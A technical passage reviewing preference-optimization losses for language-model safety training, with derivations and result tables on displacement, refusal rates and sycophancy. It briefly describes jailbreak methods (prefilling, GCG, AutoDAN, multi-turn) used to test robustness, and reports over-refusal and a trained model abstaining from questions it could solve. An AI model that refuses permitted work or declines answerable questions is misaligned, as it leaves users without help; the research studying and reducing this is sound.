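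But GRPO samples fresh answers during training, so it can respond if the warnings become rarer. With six safe answers out of eight, each has an advantage of +0.58. If later groups contain only two, each has an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO reinforces each warning more strongly. A fixed DPO dataset can't adjust like this. Fresh sampling doesn't always prevent collapse, though, since the search agents collapsed despite it.

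The correction also requires groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers. If the model answers safely with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight answers contains both safe and unsafe ones 99% of the time at $p = 0.5$, but only 8% of the time at $p = 0.01$. A model that almost always gives the unsafe answer therefore gets almost no signal to change.

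Maths answers can be marked right or wrong, but safety training usually needs a judge, and the update depends on whether the judge's scores are binary or graded. If every refusal scores 1 and every compliant answer scores 0, a group of eight refusals produces no update. This avoids the problem in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where DPO had to rank one refusal above another. Graded scores can bring that ranking back. If four refusals score 0.91 and four score 0.90, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had refused and four had complied. This result is calculated from the formula and does not come from an experiment.

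The most direct measurement on safety behaviour comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. With a safe-or-unsafe reward, half of their groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe and gave no signal. They also measured harmful answers and over-refusal before and after ordinary GRPO:

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
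|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% to 32.6% | 8.3% to 32.0% | 0.8% to 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% to 27.7% | 4.5% to 2.2% | 0.4% to 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% to 31.9% | 63.6% to 24.0% | 1.2% to 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% to 18.8% | 54.0% to 7.7% | 0.4% to 25.6% |

GRPO usually made the models safer, but it sometimes greatly increased over-refusal. The exception is Qwen3-4B, whose rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT nearly quadrupled. This looks like the drop in refusals under DPO, but displacement may not be the cause, because SafeChain, an SFT method that doesn't train the model against any answers, raised the same rate to 41.2%.

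For groups with no safe answers, Chen and colleagues added SFT on safe reference answers. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe answers among those sampled for harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. *CHASE* (2026) similarly combines GRPO with SFT to teach models to refuse disguised harmful requests. GRPO produces occasional refusals, and SFT on the best of them makes refusing more consistent. If the model never refuses a prompt, another model supplies the refusal.

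Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards declining everything. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. This happens because penalties on questions the model gets wrong lower its general tendency to answer, including on questions it gets right, and not because the questions are worded similarly. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress.

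Once answers are rare, GRPO's scaling also cancels the effect of the size of the developer's penalty for wrong answers, λ. If only one of eight attempts contains an answer, that attempt's advantage is +2.65 if the answer is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. With λ at 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but Che and colleagues show that GRPO trains it towards a threshold of 50% when answers are rare. To avoid this, they have the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment.

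## Loss functions that keep the preferred answer probable

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so researchers have proposed several losses that also depend on the preferred answer's probability. All of them act on the whole answer, including the words both answers share, which limits how well they can separate two nearly identical answers.

### An added SFT term

The simplest change adds SFT on the preferred answer to the DPO loss:

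$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

The developer chooses the positive constant $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the new term. The upward and downward pushes in a plain DPO step are equally strong, and the SFT term strengthens the upward one. If $\rho$ is the upward push divided by the downward one, a small step changes the two log-probabilities by

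$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\rho\,\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right),$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\rho\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right).$$

Plain DPO has $\rho = 1$. Yuan and colleagues derived the matching condition for margin-based losses in general: the preferred answer gains probability if the inner product is below $\rho\,\|g^+\|^2$, and the rejected answer loses it if the inner product is below $\|g^-\|^2/\rho$. Raising $\rho$ therefore makes the first condition easier to meet and the second one harder. For the earlier example in which both answers fall, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the changes are:

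| $\rho$ | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The safe answer becomes more probable and the unsafe one less probable only if $\rho$ lies between 1.25 and 1.8. Below that range both become less probable, and above it both become more probable, so a developer who adds too much SFT on the safe answer also makes the unsafe one more likely. When the gradients overlap, the top of the range is $1/\cos^2$ times the bottom, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. That factor is 1.44 at a similarity of 0.83, 1.11 at 0.95, and 1.02 at 0.99. The more similar the two answers are to the model, the less likely a given value of $\lambda$ is to raise the probability of the safe one while lowering that of the unsafe one.

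The ratio also rises during training, because DPO's push weakens as the margin grows while the SFT push does not. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, $\rho$ starts at 2 and reaches 4.5 when the margin is 18. Late in training the SFT term dominates, which keeps the preferred answer probable but leaves much less pressure against the rejected one.

The loss term keeps the preferred answer probable. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but discarding pairs with similar answers raised refusal rates more.

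### DPO-Positive

Pal's group proposed DPO-Positive, which strengthens the upward push only when the preferred answer has fallen below its reference probability. Let $u^+$ and $u^-$ be the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since the start of training, so that the margin is $u^+ - u^-$. The loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[u^+ - u^- - \lambda\max(0,\,-u^+)\right]\right).$$

If the preferred answer's probability is at or above its reference level, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If it is below, any further drop counts $1+\lambda$ times as much, so $\rho$ becomes $1+\lambda$.

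This switch can work as a regulator. With the same gradients and $\lambda = 1$, an ordinary step lowers the preferred answer by 1, and a corrective step with $\rho = 2$ raises it by 3. If the gradients stayed constant, training would settle into three ordinary steps for each corrective one. After each four-step cycle, the preferred answer would be back where it started, and the rejected answer would have fallen by 11. A fixed SFT term could match this only if the developer happened to choose the right $\lambda$.

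The floor is soft, however, because the penalty sits inside the sigmoid, where a large enough drop in the rejected answer's log-probability can offset it. In the painkiller example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the safe answer's log-probability could fall by 15 and the loss would still reach 0.153 if the unsafe answer's fell by 48 instead of 33. DPO-Positive also penalizes only a drop in the total for the whole answer, so a large gain on the words that warn heavy drinkers could hide a loss in the dosing sentence that follows.

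### Anchored losses

The CLAIR experiment used two anchored losses, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to tie each answer to its own reference probability. The one that aims to raise the preferred answer is APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta u^+) + \sigma(\beta u^-).$$

The one that aims to lower both answers is APO-down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta u^+) - \sigma(\beta u^+ - \beta u^-).$$

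The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so the gradient on each quantity shrinks as that quantity moves away from its starting value. This limits how far training moves the probability of any one answer.

APO-zero's loss pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, but it doesn't guarantee that they will move that way. The two pushes are equally strong at the start of training, so the first step points in the same direction as DPO's, and the preferred answer can fall. The two methods differ later in training. If the safe painkiller answer has fallen by 15 and the unsafe one by 33, the push on the unsafe answer has weakened more, $\rho$ has risen to about 4.3, and the loss pulls the safe answer back up.

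On all four datasets that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested, APO-zero left both the preferred and the rejected answers more likely than DPO or APO-down did. This is consistent with the trade-off in the entanglement condition.

APO-down suits data whose preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes. If the model's usual answers score 9 out of 10, making an answer that scores 8 more likely would make the model worse, even if that answer was rightly preferred to one that scores 6. DPO was not the best loss on any dataset tested.

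The choice is less clear for pairs the model wrote itself, where the preferred answer is only slightly better than usual. On the August version of the benchmark, APO-zero had the higher best score, but APO-down had the higher mean gain (3.06 points against 2.19). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing its loss individually.

That suggestion could backfire for refusals. If a model already refuses well, the preferred refusal will often be no better than its usual one, so the quality rule would select APO-down, which lowers the probability of both refusals in a pair. Plain DPO did the same in the experiment where refusal rates collapsed. For safety data, a developer should also ask whether the preferred answer is a kind of behaviour that must stay common.

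### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected answer instead of strengthening the other one. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[u^+ - f\,u^-\right]\right).$$

DPO-Shift sets $\rho$ to $1/f$. One step of DPO-Shift provably leaves the preferred answer's log-probability higher than a DPO step would by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$. The effect on the margin is proportional to $(1-f)\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, the effect on log-probability was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the effect on the margin was negative for 81.7%. For most pairs, then, a smaller $f$ makes the preferred answer more probable but reduces the margin.

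The researchers trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with ten fixed values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.95, and also let $f$ rise or fall during training. Smaller values made preferred answers likelier but more often failed to widen the margin on test pairs. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores 80 multi-turn conversations out of 10, small values did worse than DPO:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
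| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The gains over DPO are small, and no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO on Qwen, but preferred answers stayed much more probable than under DPO. At $f = 0.95$, the perplexity of preferred test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower values mean more probable answers. At $f = 1.05$, however, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

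Near-identical pairs may need a smaller factor $f$ than ordinary ones. With the gradients used above, the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected answer less probable only if $f$ is between 0.56 and 0.8. At 0.95, the preferred answer would still lose 0.75 per step, compared with 1 under DPO.

The following table uses the painkiller example to show which outcomes each loss favours. The safe and unsafe answers change by −15 and −33 when both fall, by +3 and −15 when they move apart, and by +20 and +2 when both rise, so the margin is always 18. The settings are $\beta = 0.1$, with $\lambda = 0.01$ for the SFT term, $\lambda = 1$ for DPO-Positive and $f = 0.75$ for DPO-Shift. Lower values are better, but only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

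| Loss | Before training | Both fall | Move apart | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO with SFT term | 1.093 | 0.703 | 0.523 | 0.353 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.320 | 0.216 | 0.146 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.147 | −0.392 | −0.331 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.676 | −0.284 | +0.023 |

Only APO-zero is lowest for the outcome a safety developer wants. The SFT term and DPO-Shift are lowest in the last column, where the model has become about seven times likelier to tell heavy drinkers that they can take the drug as usual. This holds for any positive $\lambda$ and any $f$ below 1. A developer who uses either of these two losses should track the unsafe answers as closely as the safe ones.

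### Other ways to measure distance from the reference model

DPO derives from a goal with two parts, earning a high reward and staying close to the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the closeness. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* examines which other measures could replace it. Each measure in the family has the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

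and the KL divergence is the case $\phi(t) = t\ln t$. In the resulting loss, the derivative of $\phi$ takes the place of DPO's logarithms.

The paper proves that the same loss follows from a weaker goal that penalises distance only on the answers in the dataset. Let $c$ be the ratio at which $\phi$ is smallest. If $c$ is at most 1 and some answer outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those inside it, every optimal solution to the weaker goal gives each answer in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so preferred and rejected answers would both lose at least 63% of their reference probability.

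To avoid displacement, the researchers propose choosing a $\phi$ whose minimum lies at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. At $c = 1$, the bound no longer implies a fall but still allows one. The result also applies only to optimal solutions, not to the path training takes.

They tested $\phi(t) = (\ln t)^2/2$, which gives a loss named SquaredPO:

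$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[u^+e^{-u^+} - u^-e^{-u^-}\right]\right).$$

The SquaredPO paper describes the method as DPO with a $\beta$ that adapts to each answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient therefore vanishes sooner than in DPO. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in the experiment, suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer has fallen by 4 and that of the rejected answer by 6. The SquaredPO loss and its gradient are then practically zero, whereas the DPO loss is still 0.683, close to its starting value. SquaredPO also limits gains, because the loss lowers the preferred answer's probability once it exceeds $e$ (about 2.7) times its probability under the reference model.

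Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved accordingly when the researchers trained it to summarise Reddit posts. Preferred summaries still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% went on falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's:

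| Passes through the data | SquaredPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its 51% win rate means training hardly improved the summaries. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for the new loss, so SquaredPO may do better with tuning. The experiment shows that the loss is hard to overtrain, which is useful, but not yet that it can teach a preference without displacement.

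Two other methods do not change the divergence. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that maintains the length-adjusted combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers. In a minimal pair, this would let probability move from the unsafe answer to the safe one while limiting how much shifts to answers outside the pair. *AlphaPO* changes the shape of the reward through a parameter $\alpha$, which controls how far training lowers the preferred answer's probability to get a larger margin.

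### Training refusal and removing harmful content separately

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, built a loss specifically for safety. They argue that DPO stops reinforcing a refusal too early, because both of its pushes weaken once the refusal is sufficiently ahead of the harmful answer. Their method, DOOR, gives each answer a separate term:

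$$-\ln\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma(-\beta u^-).$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal $y^+$, conditioned on the harmful request and the first few tokens of a harmful answer, $y^-_{<k}$. This trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and its gradient shrinks as that answer becomes less probable.

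The researchers took harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and another collection, HEx-PHI. A safety-trained model wrote the refusals, and a copy that they had deliberately trained to comply wrote the harmful answers. They also included ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. After training, they attacked the models in several ways. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for prompt text that defeats refusals, and multi-turn attacks lead up to the request gradually. The table gives the share of successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and the refusal rate on the harmless requests of XSTest:

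| Test | Original | SFT on refusals | DPO | DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% |
| GCG | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN | 19.8% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| Multi-turn | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| Over-refusal | 40.9% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 40.7% |

DOOR resisted every attack better than DPO and caused less over-refusal. Most of its advantage against prefilling came from the SFT term, since SFT alone did nearly as well. The second term mattered more against GCG and AutoDAN. None of the methods helped much against multi-turn attacks. On Gemma-2-2B, prefilling attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time after DPO, 1.0% after SFT and 0.9% after DOOR, and over-refusal was again highest after DPO. A version of DOOR with per-token weights further reduced successful prefilling attacks on both models but raised over-refusal to 44.0%.

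Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a harmful opening, the refusals were less probable in the DPO-trained models than in the original model. The training pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, so displacement can affect refusals even when the two answers do opposite things. Resistance to prefilling still improved, so displacement did not make the models less safe here.

DOOR may work less well on minimal pairs. Without the harmful opening, its upward push on the safe answer and downward push on the unsafe one start out equal, as in DPO, and the balance then shifts towards the safe answer as the unsafe one becomes less probable. With the gradients used above and Zhao and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.5, the unsafe answer's log-probability would stop falling after a drop of about 1.9, because each further push on the safe answer would also raise the unsafe one. The unsafe answer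 would still be about one-seventh as probable as before. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions share far less text than a minimal pair does, so this problem should be milder in the data the researchers used.

### Whether to discard similar pairs

If no setting of a loss suits a pair, a developer can drop the pair. Filtering worked in the refusal experiment, but it also prevents the model from learning anything from the dropped pair, including the distinction a minimal pair is written to teach.

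*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs, those whose answers have similar ratings, but trains on them with SFT. MixDPO sorts pairs by the gap between the two answers' ratings. It uses DPO on pairs with a large gap, then SFT on the preferred answers of the rest. With a threshold of half a rating point, 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs counted as difficult.

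Their comparison on Llama-3-8B included SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, three losses that already contain a term for the preferred answer, and SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% |
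| SLiC-HF | 5.20% | 5.71% | 14.4% |
| CPO | 4.25% | 9.69% | 12.8% |
| ORPO | 5.43% | 7.08% | 14.4% |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% |

Supporting the preferred answer on every pair did worse than plain DPO, while supporting it only on difficult pairs did better on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison is confounded because the three losses also differ from DPO in other ways, and the main results do not include DPO-Positive. MixDPO also lost to DPO on Arena-Hard. A further test isolates the choice between discarding difficult pairs and using them for SFT. After identical DPO training on the easy pairs, adding SFT on the difficult ones gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than stopping there. But when Pang and colleagues increased the amount of SFT by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, the length-adjusted rate fell from 14.42% to 3.80%, well below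 plain DPO.

MixDPO chooses the loss for each pair by its rating gap, and two answers with similar wording can still have a large gap. It would use SFT for two equally good refusals, which avoids ranking one above the other. The painkiller pair should get a large gap from any rater who notices the dangerous sentence, so MixDPO would train on it with DPO. Using SFT on that pair could be worse because, with the gradients used above, an SFT step that raises the safe answer by 4 raises the unsafe one by 5.

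*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* keeps the comparison but avoids the gradient of a preference loss. Its method, ComPO, selects pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3. The painkiller answers, at −40 and −42, would qualify. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, ComPO tries at least 1,600 tiny random changes to the model's output layer. A change passes if it makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected answers less likely, on average over a small batch. ComPO then combines the results into one update that favours the changes that passed, but skips the update unless more than 20% passed.

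The paper reports length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four models:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without close pairs | Same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71% | 9.41% | 11.66% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% | 26.17% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14% | 4.28% | 5.39% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% | 35.79% |

Discarding the close pairs made almost no difference, and ComPO improved all four scores, though Mistral-7B Instruct's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% after DPO to 10.5%. The log-probabilities of individual answers changed very little. In six trials on one pair with Llama-3-8B Instruct, the preferred answer's rose by at most 0.033 and the rejected answer's fell by at most 0.115. The method also needs a lot of compute, with each run using 30 GPUs.

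These gains probably come from pairs that have similar probabilities but fairly different text. For a single pair, the share of small random changes that make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable equals the angle between their gradients divided by 360 degrees. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the angle is 18 degrees, so only 5% of the changes would do both. The share would exceed the 20% threshold only if the similarity in the output layer were below about 0.31. ComPO would therefore skip most pairs that the model represents as nearly identical.

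## Training on the words that differ

The losses discussed so far treat each answer mostly as a unit. Other methods change how much each token counts, so that training can push hard on the words that make an answer unsafe and lightly on the rest. Let $a_t$ be the change in a token's log-probability from the reference model. These methods replace the margin in the DPO loss with a weighted one,

$$m_w = \sum_t w_t^+\,a_t^+ \;-\; \sum_t w_t^-\,a_t^-,$$

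where $w_t^+$ and $w_t^-$ are the weights of the tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. Masking a token means giving it a weight of 0. The model still reads the token as context for later ones, but the token no longer counts towards the score.

### Masking a shared opening

In plain DPO, masking the opening that both answers share has no effect, because the opening already cancels out of the margin.

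Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, nevertheless report a benefit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning paths from a search tree, where a correct and an incorrect path for the same problem can begin with the same steps. Masking these steps was the last of four changes to their DPO training. They had already switched to shorter reasoning paths, softened the loss to allow for wrong preference labels, and added an SFT term. Adding the mask had mixed effects:

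| Test | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| MATH, harder maths | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| AIME, competition maths | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Blocksworld, planning | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| Following instructions in English | 78.9% | 77.2% |

The softened loss can't explain the differences, because it too depends only on the margin. The SFT term might explain them if the mask also covers that term, because the model would then no longer be trained to imitate the opening of the correct path. The paper compares its mask to the one that hides padding, which leaves unclear whether the mask covers the SFT term. If it doesn't, the differences probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

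When a loss averages over tokens instead of adding them up, masking an opening also gives each remaining token more weight, because the loss is divided by fewer tokens. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes this effect when masking shared openings in reinforcement learning. In the safe painkiller answer, masking the 15 words before the edit would leave 32 of 47 words and raise the weight of each by 47%.

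Shared words after the edit don't cancel exactly, so masking them changes even plain DPO.

### How TD-DPO assigns weights

Lai and colleagues developed TD-DPO for their edited therapy dialogues, where plain DPO had reduced sycophancy but made answers longer and more repetitive. The method has four steps:

1. Find the longest run of text that appears in both answers and mark it as shared.
2. Do the same with the pieces to its left and right until they have nothing in common. The remaining text is edited.
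3. In the rejected answer, give edited tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5.
4. Keep all weights in the preferred answer at 1, and train with the DPO loss on the weighted margin.

In the painkiller pair, a word-by-word search for matching text would first find the 25-word dosing sentence and then the 15-word opening. It would also match "it", which happens to occur in both "before taking it" and "you can take it as usual". Training would then push at double strength against "you can take" and "as usual", and at half strength against everything else in the unsafe answer, including the "it" in the dangerous phrase.

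For their Chinese dialogues, the researchers compared the answers character by character and then converted the result to tokens. Comparing tokens directly gave almost the same result, with one fewer of the 182 test answers free of sycophancy. The best weights in their search were 2 for edited tokens and 0.5 for shared tokens. Performance dropped when the weight on edited tokens was much higher or the weight on shared tokens was close to zero.

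### The net upward push

Unequal weights mean that the opening no longer cancels. Each of its tokens enters the weighted margin once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of −0.5, which leaves

$$(1 - 0.5)\,a_t = 0.5\,a_t.$$

A training step therefore makes the opening more likely, following the same gradient direction as SFT on those words. TD-DPO acts partly like an added SFT term, except that its effect weakens as the weighted margin grows.

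This also lets the model reduce the loss without learning the distinction. Suppose the log-probability of the opening rises by 10 and nothing else changes. The weighted margin grows by 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.474. Both the safe and the unsafe answer become about 22,000 times more likely, but after writing the opening, the model is no more likely than before to continue with the unsafe phrase.

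For shared words after the edit, halving the weight reduces the downward push but may not reverse it. Take the simplified model from Yuan and colleagues, in which a shared token has probability $p$ after the preferred wording and $q$ after the rejected wording, with only one alternative token. If the rejected copy has weight $w$, the token's log-probability in the preferred answer changes by

$$2(1-p)\left[(1-p) - w(1-q)\right].$$

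With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the token loses 0.06 under plain DPO and 0.02 when $w = 0.5$. It gains probability only if $w$ is below 0.25.

Doubling the weight on edited words also unbalances the pushes on the two competing tokens where the answers first differ. This brings back the squeezing effect. In the painkiller answer, the effect is harmless if the word the model already favours at that point is another way to start a warning.

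### Five ways to weight the shared words

Lai and colleagues also tried applying the weights to the preferred answer only, or to both answers. In a stricter test, they masked the shared words on both sides. The results on Qwen2.5-7B fit the derivation well:

| Training | Weight of shared words, preferred | Weight of shared words, rejected | Net push on the opening | Answers free of sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Repeated four-word sequences |
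|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86.81% | 17.76 | 4.13% |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 92.31% | 7.75 | 0.33% |
| Preferred answer reweighted | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 80.77% | 17.16 | 5.28% |
| Both answers reweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 90.11% | 11.00 | 1.41% |
| Shared words masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.91% | 9.32 | 0.45% |

Scores were highest for the only version that pushes the probability of the opening up and lowest for the only one that pushes it down. The model's predictions for shared words also drifted furthest from the SFT model's when the researchers reweighted only the preferred answer. A net downward push on those words is the more direct explanation for this drift, because this version halves their weight in the preferred answer and leaves it at 1 in the rejected one. The researchers instead attribute the drift to stronger updates to shared words on the preferred side.

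Masking the shared words lowered the proportion of sycophancy-free answers from 92.31% to 87.91%, a difference of eight test answers. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared words keep the model's language stable. This is plausible and fits the secure-coding experiment, where training only on the differing tokens made some programs incoherent.

Compared with plain DPO, masking cut repetition from 4.13% to 0.45% and nearly halved answer length. Neither version put a net push on the opening, so the improvement must come from the shared words after the edit, including the end-of-answer token, or from the weights on the edited words. This suggests that contrasting shared words causes much of the damage and that giving them some upward push helps further.

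The benefit also depends on the quality of the edits. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote them instead of GPT-4.1, TD-DPO reached 85.71%, slightly below plain DPO on GPT-4.1's edits. On a sycophancy dataset of multiple-choice questions, the model trained with TD-DPO answered 73.46% correctly, compared with 70.76% for plain DPO. Lai and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the dataset's answers, which differ mainly in the option they choose rather than in a small edit.

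### Weights from gradients

Comparing wording is only a rough way to find the tokens whose penalty would hurt the preferred answer. GAW-PO, the method from Dutulescu and colleagues, measures this more directly. For each token in the rejected answer, it takes the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer. It does the same with the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset, and uses the larger of the two results as the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that penalising the token would work against the preferred answers. The weight is

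$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right),$$

where the maximum runs over all tokens in the same rejected answer. If three tokens score 4, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62.

The score takes context into account, unlike a text search. In one rejected answer that classified several chemical oxides, the token "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* also gives less weight to matching tokens, but its test ignores context, so a wrong number counts as matching if it appears anywhere in the preferred answer.

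The formula keeps the weight of every token in the rejected answer between about 0.27 and 0.73, while every token in the preferred answer has a weight of 1. GAW-PO therefore pushes a shared opening upwards too, with a net weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. It also penalizes even the most harmful token in the rejected answer less than plain DPO does.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks in maths, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. GAW-PO averaged 41.99%, compared with 41.02% for DPO and 39.86% before preference training. It had the best score on eight benchmarks, but two of them, BBH and LiveCodeBench, account for almost three quarters of the average gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.76%, below the original model's 31.47%.

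GAW-PO used a learning rate five times higher than DPO's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. In a second experiment, both methods used the higher rate while $\beta$ varied. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main comparison, they performed similarly, so much of the 0.97-point gain may come from the learning rate.

The methods separated when $\beta$ was small. DPO did best at around 0.02 and collapsed at lower values. GAW-PO kept working, and at 0.002 it averaged 47.82%, better than DPO at any setting. Two control runs at that value show how much of the stability came from choosing the right tokens:

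| Weights on rejected tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82% |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73% |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46% |

A uniform weight of 0.489 gives the same loss as DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. The uniform weight avoided the collapse without identifying particular tokens, so most of the stability came from weakening the penalty overall. Choosing weights by gradient added about two points, more than half of which came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+. These results support using GAW-PO for aggressive training, but they are weaker evidence on whether it could replace DPO at ordinary settings.

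### Restoring tokens the model is unsure of

TAB-PO, from Fodeh and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss and adds support for individual tokens in the preferred answer. At each step, it selects the preferred tokens whose current probability is below a threshold $\tau$. It then adds

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U} -\ln\pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+),$$

where $U$ is the set of selected tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. If there are none, the term is zero. This is SFT restricted to words the model is unsure of, and it can raise an improbable token in the shared opening, which plain DPO can't do directly.

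TAB-PO would push up the probability of any word in the dosing sentence if it fell below the threshold, whereas DPO-Positive responds only when the log-probability of the whole answer drops. The TAB-PO term averages over the selected tokens, so each token gets a stronger push when fewer are selected.

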